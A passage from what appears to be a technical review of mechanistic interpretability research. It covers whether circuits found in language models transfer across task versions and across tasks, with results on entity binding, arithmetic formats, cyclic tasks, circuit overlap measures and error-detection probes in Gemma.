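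For each version, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. The circuit consisted of the 5% of connections with the largest estimated effects on the answer. They then tested each circuit on the prompts of another version, where they compared it with that version's own circuit:

shortfall = faithfulness of the version's own circuit − faithfulness of the borrowed circuit

With only 200 test prompts, a small shortfall could be due to chance. To estimate how large a chance difference could be, the researchers drew two random samples from a version's test prompts, with repeats allowed, and scored the same circuit on both. They did this 2,000 times. A version's noise floor is the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded. It was typically 0.056, but ranged from 0.013 to 0.219. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the noise floors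 of both versions.

| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 136 pairs** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

One of the largest shortfalls was in Qwen2.5, on prompts that list eight objects and ask about the last. The circuit built from these prompts had a faithfulness of 0.93 on them, while the circuit built from questions about the first object scored 0.27. The paper's full results show that the first-object circuit scored 0.80 on its own prompts, so it fell from 0.80 to 0.27, not from 0.93 as the main text says. The eighth-object circuit did transfer to questions about the first object.

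Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for one-way transfer. The mechanism for one version may include everything the other version needs, or the two mechanisms may be distinct but overlap.

#### How much the totals show

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect one task. The pairs also overlap a great deal, because the eight versions with questions about different positions in a list produce 28 pairs in each of two models.

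A transfer can count as failed even when the shortfall is very small. In the addition results, no borrowed circuit fell short by more than about 0.03, but two pairs still count as one-way because the noise floors were so low.

Some failures to transfer may also reflect a poor circuit. One circuit in GPT-2 small, built for sentences that name the recipient before the giver, scored 0.59 on its own prompts and 0.52 on sentences with the opposite order. This small drop counted as a failed transfer because the circuit built for the opposite order scored 0.85 on those sentences.

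Conversely, a circuit taken from another version of the task passes the test no matter how far its score exceeds 1, the score that would match the full model. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two. The test counts this as a successful transfer, although the circuit clearly does not reproduce what the model does.

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms, because a single weak circuit cannot explain a failure in both directions:

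| Versions compared (A and B) | Model | Shortfall of A's circuit on B | Shortfall of B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and letter labels | GPT-2 small | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Names and letter labels | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Names and letter labels | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Three people and an added sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| First and eighth object | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.18 |
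| Third and eighth object | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Fourth and eighth object | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Replacing names with letter labels produced a two-way failure in all three models, the most consistent result. The last pair only just qualifies, because one of its shortfalls is 0.059 and the noise floor is 0.053.

#### Different connections, same computation

Comparing lists of connections would have been less informative than testing the circuits. When Rai and colleagues built two circuits from separate halves of the same version's prompts, the circuits shared only 58% of their combined connections. Circuits from different versions typically shared 54% when both transferred, 55% when only one did, and 45% when neither did.

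This fits the finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues that circuits for copying rare and common words looked different but were interchangeable. They found the same pattern in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" despite a distracting noun between the subject and the verb.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different components for copying and for answering from memory, and in these networks the researchers' method found circuits that differed in both function and structure.

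Their result also agrees with the last row of the 136-pair comparison, where every circuit for continuing a sequence transferred. Copying seems to work in much the same way whichever tokens a model copies, and for repeated patterns of different lengths, but the same can't be assumed for entity binding.

### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

A researcher could try to avoid the problem by including many versions in one set of prompts. If a single circuit is faithful to the whole set, it might seem to be the mechanism for all of them. Rai and colleagues tested this reasoning by mixing prompts from two different tasks. These are their results for addition and entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B:

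| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked well on the other task, but the circuit from the mixed prompts worked well on both. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 55% only in the one for entity binding, 15% only in the one for addition, and 2% in neither. The search had largely combined two circuits, which could not be seen from the faithfulness scores.

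In GPT-2 small, a circuit built from a mixture of prompts did as well on the indirect object task as a circuit built for that task alone, once the task made up 40% of the prompts. The mixture therefore does not have to be even.

Rai and colleagues found the pattern in all ten combinations of tasks and models they tried with their main search method. A cruder method reproduced it in seven of nine. In one of the exceptions, the circuit from the mixed prompts scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively covered only one task. They conclude that a circuit search can merge two mechanisms without this showing in the score, but does not always do so.

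#### Sorting the prompts first

Their remedy is to group the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every connection contributes to the answer.
2. Keep the most important connections, which together account for 99% of the total.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group prompts that rely on similar connections.
4. Search for a circuit in each group in the usual way.

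The algorithm receives no labels showing which task or version a prompt comes from. When the researchers gave it prompts from several tasks, every group it formed contained prompts from only one task, in all three models.

Separating versions of one task was harder. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, the algorithm mostly put the two versions in different groups. The groups' circuits explained different versions clearly in four of these pairs and more weakly in a fifth, while random groups produced such a division in two. For the other pairs, the algorithm's groups did not consistently give better results than random ones. The method therefore works best when the difference between versions is large.

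In the tests within one task, Rai and colleagues also told the algorithm how many groups to form. When an automatic rule chose the number instead, the algorithm typically split two or three versions into ten groups. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar task would not know the right number, and would also have to work out what the prompts in each group have in common. There is no established way to decide which circuit should apply to a new prompt. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which seems right.

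### Entity binding in short and long lists

Research on entity binding shows that a well-supported finding can describe only part of a task. After reading "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model can answer the question "Who loves pie?" Earlier experiments suggested that it does so by position, first identifying pie as part of the second pair and then retrieving the name from that pair.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, report that the evidence for this account was strong for lists of two or three pairs. Studies of lists of seven also found retrieval by position, but it predicted the models' answers poorly. The researchers proposed two further mechanisms:

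- **Lexical:** the model looks for the word in the question and retrieves whatever was stored alongside it.
- **Reflexive:** the model follows a pointer to the answer itself.

In "Tim loves tea", no information about tea can reach the position of "Tim", because attention only runs backwards. The model therefore cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name that has "tea" stored with it. The reflexive mechanism solves this by storing a pointer to "Tim" later in the text.

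#### A patch with three possible outcomes

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts in which they would come apart:

| | Original prompt | Source of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
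| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | Tea | Pie |

The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the source into the original prompt, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If the copied activations encode the position "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If they encode the word "Ann", it should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original prompt. If they encode a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer would remain "tea".

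The patch could also have produced "pie" by copying the finished answer. The researchers tested this by changing the source so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The activations at the earlier layer must therefore hold a pointer, which works only if the word is in the original prompt.

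#### What happens in the middle of a list

When Gemma 2 2B was given a list of 20 groups of items, position almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that position still indicated roughly where the answer was. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms make the location more precise. Which of them matters more depends on whether the answer comes early or late within its group.

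Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three into a formula for the score of each group's item:

score = position term + lexical bonus + reflexive bonus

The position term is a bell curve that is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each bonus goes to a single group, the one its mechanism picks out. The researchers then compared the formula's predictions with the patched model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical:

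| Account of retrieval | Average similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.50 |

The original account, in which the model retrieves exactly the right position, made worse predictions than assuming every group was equally likely. Allowing for blur in the position improved the predictions greatly. The early experiments correctly showed that models use position and how they handle short lists, but it was a mistake to treat this as a general account of binding.

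Short lists made the error hard to detect. In a list of two, every pair is first or last, where the positional mechanism works well. Some early studies also used only questions about the last item in each group, for which the reflexive mechanism matters least.

The three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and the researchers tested two of the models on ten tasks. As they added filler sentences between the groups, the balance among the mechanisms at first stayed much the same. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The newer account is much broader than the old one, but the strength of each mechanism still depends on the prompt.

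The grouping experiment by Rai and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In both models they tested on entity binding, their algorithm separated questions about the first and eighth objects from the rest but mixed up questions about the middle ones. Geva co-wrote both papers, but their methods have little in common.

### A circuit that outlasts its explanation

For the indirect object task, the components generalized further than the description of what they do. In the original account, GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name, so it should fail when both names occur twice. But when Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, the model still usually ranked the right name above the other.

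*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits on changed prompts of this kind. The model reused all the heads of the original circuit, with only some additional connections into them. This is good evidence that the circuit is more than a product of 15 sentence templates.

Nainani and colleagues' faithfulness results are harder to interpret. The original circuit outscored the full model on the changed prompts. They traced this to ablating everything outside the circuit, so the high score doesn't show that the intact model solves these prompts the way the circuit does, though on its own it could easily be mistaken for confirmation of the original algorithm.

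### Arithmetic in digits and words

If a mechanism carries over to some prompts but not others, knowing which ones might help predict where the model will succeed. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, using 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits, then spelled them out in English, Spanish and Italian.

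To find the circuit for each format, they paired every problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each MLP unit made the model prefer the answer it gave to the original problem over the one it gave to the swapped problem, and took the top 1% of units as the circuit. This method works even when both answers are wrong, which matters because the models often failed on problems written in words.

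| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not statistically significant) |

Overlap here is the number of units the two circuits share, divided by the number that are in at least one of them. Models did better on formats whose circuits overlapped more with the digit circuit, and models with more overlap tended to be more accurate. With only 13 models, the correlations are imprecise.

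The researchers also measured how much each problem relied on the digit circuit by adding up the estimated effects of that circuit's units. The model almost always got the problem wrong when this total was low, and although it was more likely to be right when the total was high, it still often failed. Using the familiar mechanism therefore seems close to necessary for solving these problems, but not sufficient.

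In Llama 3.1 8B, the measure did at least as well as probes trained to predict correct answers, without needing an answer key. It did not do better than a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token. In English, reliance on the digit circuit explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness, and uncertainty explained 11.9%. In Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. The circuit measure still added information beyond uncertainty in all three languages, and unlike uncertainty alone, it gives some indication of why the model fails.

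De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that a model can use the same units for two formats without performing the same computation. They also have no theory of when the relationship should hold.

The addition prompts in the 136-pair comparison used the same digits but different wording, as in "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" Llama 3.1 8B solved nearly all of these prompts, and the circuits were almost interchangeable. Rewording the question seems to matter much less than rewriting the numbers, although both might count as a change of format.

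#### Circuit stability

Earlier research made a similar prediction for whole tasks based on circuit stability, the degree to which a model uses the same circuit across different inputs to a task. In case studies of arithmetic and Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false" with operators such as "and"), stability predicted how well models generalised to problems of other lengths and structures.

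This is useful even without an explanation of the circuit, because someone could measure stability on the available prompts and use it to judge how far to trust a model on new ones. But Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the research did not test whether circuits that differed in structure also differed in function. In their own experiments, each run drew new words from the same frequency range, and the circuits changed from run to run while the computation stayed the same. A low stability score could therefore partly reflect the search method.

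### From symbols to sentences

Controlled experiments often use artificial prompts in the hope that the results will apply to ordinary language. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether they do in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. Their artificial prompts contain 200 letters, each a B or a C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between two words. There is no correct answer. The researchers changed the number of Bs from 50 to 150, measured how the logit difference between the two words changed, and then looked for attention heads in Pythia-410M that carried this effect.

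Each ordinary-language prompt contains 16 short reports about something with two possible states, such as open or closed. The model has to determine whether more reports support one state than the other. Some reports use negation, and the researchers balanced the wording so that counting the word "open" would not give the answer. The intact model was right 77.2% of the time. Both the ordinary-language prompts and the artificial ones depend on the balance between two kinds of item, but the artificial prompts have no answer rule, so these are not strictly two versions of the same task.

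Li and colleagues ablated eight heads at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on the reports:

| How they chose the eight heads | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| On other ordinary-language prompts | 15.2 percentage points |
| On artificial prompts with "yes" and "no" as the two words | 8.2 points |
| At random from the same layers | 0.8 points |

The heads found with letters clearly matter for sentences, but only about half as much as heads found with sentences. Intervening on heads chosen with artificial prompts lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 8.6 points in three models, in a test that used separate numerical settings and more material.

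The researchers could not tell whether the shared heads weigh evidence or only help to produce the words "yes" and "no", because both kinds of prompt ended in a choice between those words. Other results suggest that the answer words matter. When the researchers kept the heads chosen for one pair of words and switched the answers to "yes" and "no", ablating those heads removed 77% of the effect of the letter counts, compared with 81% for newly chosen heads. With "cat" and "dog", ablating the original heads removed 38%, compared with 64% for newly chosen ones.

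The order of the letters mattered even more. The researchers chose heads using one arrangement of Bs and Cs, then tested whether patching the same heads would reproduce the effect in another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the model alone, the results ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A set of heads can therefore transfer from letters to sentences but fail when the same letters are reordered, so how similar two sets of prompts look is a poor guide to whether a finding will transfer between them.

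### Variation hidden by averages

Most of these scores are averages, and a finding can hold much better for some groups of prompts than for others, even within a single set.

The indirect object task has two basic versions, depending on which name comes first. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues found one circuit using a mixture of the two. Its faithfulness was 0.73 on the mixed test prompts. When the versions were tested separately, it was 0.76 with the giver's name first but only 0.40 with the recipient's name first. The combined score doesn't show that the circuit explains less than half of the model's behaviour when the recipient's name comes first.

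Nainani and colleagues also found that an average concealed a difference between name orders. Such differences can occur within a single component. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe research that traced the circuit separately for each prompt and found that one name mover head could carry entirely different signals for different sentence templates while playing the same overall role. If a researcher averages the head's activations over all the templates, a signal that occurs in only some of them will look weak or disappear. A researcher who studies only one template might take that signal for an essential part of the mechanism.

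*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) also exposed such variation by searching for inputs on which published circuits differed most from the full model. The circuits for indirect objects and Python documentation failed to match the model on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks. A circuit can match the model well on average and still be a poor guide to a particular prompt, which matters when using it to explain a single surprising answer.

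Steering results have the same weakness. In the abstention experiment, Gemma still answered about a third of the questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence. Perhaps steering changed the margin between answering and abstaining by a similar amount on every question, and the remaining third started with large margins. Or it may have had a strong effect on some questions and no effect, or even the opposite effect, on others. In the first case, someone could predict the abstention rate on a new set of questions from the unsteered margins, while in the second they would first need to know what determines steering's effect on a question.

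Researchers can check this by measuring the change for every question and reporting how widely it varies, including the share of questions where it is in the opposite direction from the one expected. They could then check whether the questions with different results share a feature, such as topic, length or the position of the answer.

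## Do findings hold on other tasks?

If a language model solved every task differently, researchers would need a new circuit for each one, and the full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) addressed this concern in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by looking for parts of a known circuit in a second, quite different task.

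### Early evidence for shared parts

They compared the indirect object task with one called Colored Objects. Each prompt lists three objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks what colour one of them is. The sentences have little in common with those about Mary and John, but in both tasks the model has to pick one of several candidates in the text and copy it.

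The indirect object and coloured-objects circuits in GPT-2 Medium contained 32 distinct attention heads, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. Four were only in the indirect object circuit, including three "inhibition" heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. The other three were only in the coloured-objects circuit, where they collect information about which object the question is about.

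Other pairs of tasks shared much less. Of the 18 components that GPT-2 Medium used to complete a range of years, only three were also in the indirect object circuit. Of the 16 it used to name a country's capital, four were also in that circuit, all of them attention heads that copy a token to the output.

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours and so did not help rule any out. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with another head that directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7%.

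Doing this required knowing the right answer, so the higher accuracy is not surprising in itself. But the downstream heads that copy the answer also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit. This result is more informative, and is good evidence that one part of the circuit works the same way in both tasks.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied more closely related tasks. GPT-2 small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months, with other words in between, as in a list of people and the months in which they were born. Ablating any of four attention heads harmed all three tasks:

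| Head ablated | Performance lost: numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Lan and colleagues hypothesized that a model reuses a circuit when two tasks share an abstraction. For instance, "One" and "January" both correspond to the number 1. Merullo and colleagues hoped that a fairly small number of general building blocks might explain much of what a model does. Both groups took shared components as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm.

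Another possible explanation is that nearly every task needs those components. Cutting the electricity to a house stops both the oven and the television, but this doesn't mean they work the same way.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have the same problem. Suppose a patient can still understand speech after an injury but has trouble producing it. This pattern, called a single dissociation, might mean that the injury damaged something specific to producing speech. Or producing speech might just be harder than understanding it, so any injury would affect it first.

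Another patient with the opposite problem, who speaks fluently but understands little, makes the second explanation much less plausible, because one task cannot be both harder and easier than the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as evidence that the two abilities depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

Researchers can run the same test on a language model by ablating each task's circuit and measuring the effect on both tasks. Here are two possible results, with invented numbers:

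| Circuit ablated | Specific circuits: accuracy lost on addition | Specific circuits: accuracy lost on indirect objects | Shared needs: accuracy lost on addition | Shared needs: accuracy lost on indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 60 points | 5 points | 60 points | 50 points |
| Indirect objects | 10 points | 50 points | 58 points | 52 points |

The first result is a double dissociation. In the second, each circuit matters as much to its own task as it does in the first, but it matters about equally to the other task. Testing each circuit only on its own task would not distinguish the two results.

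*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged components of language models and classified the resulting errors using a clinical test of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to attention produced different symptoms from damage to MLP blocks. The researchers warn against treating parts of a transformer as equivalents of human brain areas.

### A test with six tasks

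In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied the logic of double dissociation to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging halves of a science exam.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every unit of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of units that were in the top 10% for at least half the prompts. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with neurons, which are the individual activations inside an MLP block. The models had 234 to 1,188 components, but more than 229,000 neurons.

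Removing any tenth of a model is likely to do some harm, so Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random, equally large set of components from outside it, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. This comparison tests whether the circuit matters, and two other measures test whether it is specific to one task.

The first is the specificity gap:

specificity gap = accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when ablating each other task's circuit

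Suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and that ablating the other five circuits, one at a time, lowers it by 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 points. These five drops average 30 points, so the gap is 60 − 30 = 30 points. If the five drops were 55, 58, 60, 62 and 65 points, they would average 60 and the gap would be zero, although the addition circuit would be just as important as before.

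The second measure is the Jaccard index, which gives the overlap between two circuits:

Jaccard index = units in both circuits / units in at least one of them

In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit shared an average of 20 components with another task's circuit. Four components were only in the addition circuit and three were only in the other, so the overlap was 20 / (20 + 4 + 3) = 0.74. In Llama 3.2 3B, the overlap was 0.29, with 26 components shared, 31 only in the addition circuit and 32 only in the other.

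#### Consistent or specific, but not both

Li and Subramani estimated each unit's contribution with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, so researchers don't need to patch every unit separately.

| Units and method | Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | Harm beyond that of a random set, as a share of intact accuracy | Specificity gap |
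|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

The same components recurred from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Ablating a circuit made of neurons did much more damage to its own task than to others, but these circuits covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical prompt. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

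The 5.4-point gap is again an average across models with different results. The gap was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

For indirect objects, ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy. Li and Subramani's further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. They repeated the analysis with features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the activations, each meant to represent one concept. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each prompt's own most important features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by prompt. Searching for features that prompts share can therefore miss the ones that perform the task.

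#### How far the result goes

The Gemma addition circuit, which consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads, shows a weakness in the component results. Any other circuit made mostly of MLP blocks has to overlap with it, and no exactly matched random set can be drawn from outside it, because only two MLP blocks remain. Zeroing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would also probably ruin its performance on any task, so removing one circuit could do little more damage than removing another.

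Smaller ablations were sometimes more specific. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. Ablating only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the unshared components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on their own task, or more. The gap for neurons also shrank as circuits grew, to 18.1 and 14.8 points when they kept the top 30%, so a specificity gap found at one circuit size may not hold at another.

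Even so, the experiment shows convincingly that a circuit can pass the usual tests of importance without being specific to its task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads sent about three-quarters of its attention to the start-of-text marker on every task. Another attended to digits in addition problems and to names in the indirect object task, so it seems to pick out relevant words in general.

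Li and Subramani point out that such reuse need not be a flaw in the method. A model may learn operations that serve many purposes, and this could be part of why it generalises to new problems. If so, the shared components are worth studying for their own sake, but the label "addition circuit" would be misleading, and editing these components to change only one behaviour would be risky.

Their criticism of the earlier research seems to apply less to Merullo and colleagues' results than to Lan and colleagues'. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, and their circuits overlapped much less with those for two other tasks. They also predicted how changing one set of heads would affect another. Lan and colleagues reported that removing the MLP block in layer 9 reduced performance by more than 90% on all three sequence tasks. This is weaker evidence of a shared way to continue sequences,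 because unrelated tasks might need that block too.

Attention heads can be far more task-specific than whole circuits. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal would make a model's text resemble that of people with a particular language impairment. It ran separate searches for a task about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. In one comparison, only one of 18 such sets produced the intended impairment on both tasks.

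#### When two methods disagree

EAP-IG and RelP often selected different components for the same task in the same model, and their circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. So for component circuits, the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

One reason is that EAP-IG selected more MLP blocks, which increases the overlap between any two of its circuits. Another is that Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to approximate noising (patching corrupted activations into a clean run) and RelP to approximate denoising, so the two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

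Circuits from different papers are difficult to compare. If one group finds a circuit for arithmetic and another finds a quite different one for logic, the model may use different mechanisms for the two tasks, or the groups may have used different methods. Comparing tasks with a single method avoids this problem, but any overlap between the circuits may then partly reflect the kind of component that the method favours.

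### Months, weekdays and other cycles

Two tasks can also share a computation even when their circuits look different. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, looked for such shared computation in tasks where the model moves one or two steps forwards or backwards around a cycle, such as from Wednesday to Thursday or from March to January. Language models often represent the members of such a cycle as points arranged roughly in a circle.

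Most of the evidence comes from Qwen2.5 7B on seven cycles: months, weekdays, digits, letters of the alphabet, musical notes, clock positions and the lettered columns of a chessboard. For each cycle, Desai and Pendharkar searched a single layer for a small set of MLP neurons that could preserve at least 80% of the layer's contribution to the answer. The resulting circuits had little in common, with a median overlap of 0.122.

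They then tested whether activations from one task could repair another. Take months as the source and weekdays as the target:

1. Run a weekday prompt and zero the neurons in the months circuit, which makes the right answer less likely.
2. Run a months prompt that starts at about the same point in its cycle, and save the activations of those neurons.
3. Run the weekday prompt again with the saved activations in place of the zeros, and measure how much of the loss they restore.

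The restoration score has the same form as the patching formula, where 0 means no repair and 1 means complete repair. Across 42 pairs of tasks, the score was on average 0.651 higher (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838) when both prompts required the same step, such as one forward, than when the source prompt required a different step. Desai and Pendharkar conclude that circuits that share few neurons can still exchange activations if they perform the same operation.

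A simpler explanation for the low overlap may be that a search for a small sufficient set of neurons leaves out those that contribute but are not essential. The researchers zeroed neurons in the months circuit and counted only the cases in which this affected the weekday task, so the model must use those neurons for weekdays too, although most of them are not in the weekday circuit. The overlap between two small sufficient sets can therefore greatly understate how much the tasks share.

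The other controls limit the conclusion further. Activations with the matching step beat the average of three controls by 0.252. One of the three was the different step, which the matching step beat by 0.651, so the average advantage over the other two must have been only about 0.05:

(3 × 0.252 − 0.651) / 2 ≈ 0.05

One of those controls used activations from the opposite side of the cycle, and the other used a random set of neurons. The experiment therefore clearly shows that activations for the wrong step do harm, but it gives much weaker evidence that a repair depends on the particular neurons in the circuit.

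Caution is also warranted because only three of the seven circuits still met the 80% standard on new prompts. A finer measure of similarity between two circuits' operations barely correlated with how well the repair worked (0.031). Desai and Pendharkar also describe research on Llama 3.1 8B that found 28 neurons serving several cyclic tasks, so circuits for such tasks do not always differ.

#### What overlap can show

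A high overlap may mean that the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks, that both tasks need the same general-purpose components, or that the circuits are so large that a high overlap is almost inevitable. A low overlap may mean that the mechanisms differ, but it can also occur because the model has several components that do the same job, the search kept only a small sufficient set, or the researchers used different methods.

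Merullo and colleagues found one of these cases in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in that family. None of the ten most important heads for the indirect object task was among the ten most important for the coloured objects task. But five of the indirect object heads behaved the same way in both tasks, which comparing the two lists would not have shown. Four copied tokens, and the fifth lowered the score of the tokens it attended to.

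Researchers learn more by using the first task to predict what an intervention will do on the second, and by including an unrelated task where the intervention should do nothing. Even then, two tasks may share only the final step, such as producing "yes" or "no" in the experiments with letters and sentences. Li and colleagues advise against assuming that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting.

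### From confidence to error detection

Research on verbal confidence has followed one controlled finding to a new task. In the original experiments, the line break after Gemma's answer held information that affected its later confidence rating. Kumaran and colleagues then investigated whether the model uses information at the same position to notice its mistakes.

Gemma 3 27B worked through 7,227 trivia questions in three phases. It first answered and rated its confidence. It then saw the question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to judge the answer correct ("Y") or incorrect ("N"). Finally, it could give a different answer.

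Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers but rejected only about 31% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after the final phase. Its confidence ratings helped predict whether it would reject an answer, but when it changed a wrong answer, they did not predict whether the new one would be right.

#### What probes found at the line break

Probes on the activations at the line break predicted these outcomes better than a combination of the model's visible responses and, where relevant, whether its first answer was correct. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance:

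| What the probe predicted | Best combination of other measures | Activations at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma would accept its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer would be right, when the first was wrong | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The line break comes before the request to check the answer, so the model had computed something close to its verdict by then. The last result is the most surprising, because it suggests that the activations contain some information about which mistakes the model can fix. But the prediction scored 0.614, which is only modestly better than chance.

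The score from the probe for accepting answers had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "Y" over "N", but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. It is therefore safer to describe this information as the model's assessment of its answer than as the answer's correctness.

#### Patching and ablation

To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 of the questions. They measured error detection by d′, a standard measure in psychology of how well someone's "yes" and "no" responses separate two kinds of case. It is zero when a person, or here a model, accepts right and wrong answers equally often. As in the original patching experiment, they corrupted the answer and then restored activations at one position and layer at a time:

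| Condition | d′ |
|---|---|
| Intact prompt | 1.17 |
| Answer corrupted | 0.09 |
| Last token of the answer restored, layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break restored, layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Next token after the line break restored, any layer | No recovery |
| Final token of the prompt restored, layer 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the line break recovered (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) = 74% of the lost ability, compared with about a quarter of the lost confidence in the original study. Probes could also predict Gemma's verdict from the token after the line break, but restoring that token had no effect, so the model does not seem to use the information at that position.

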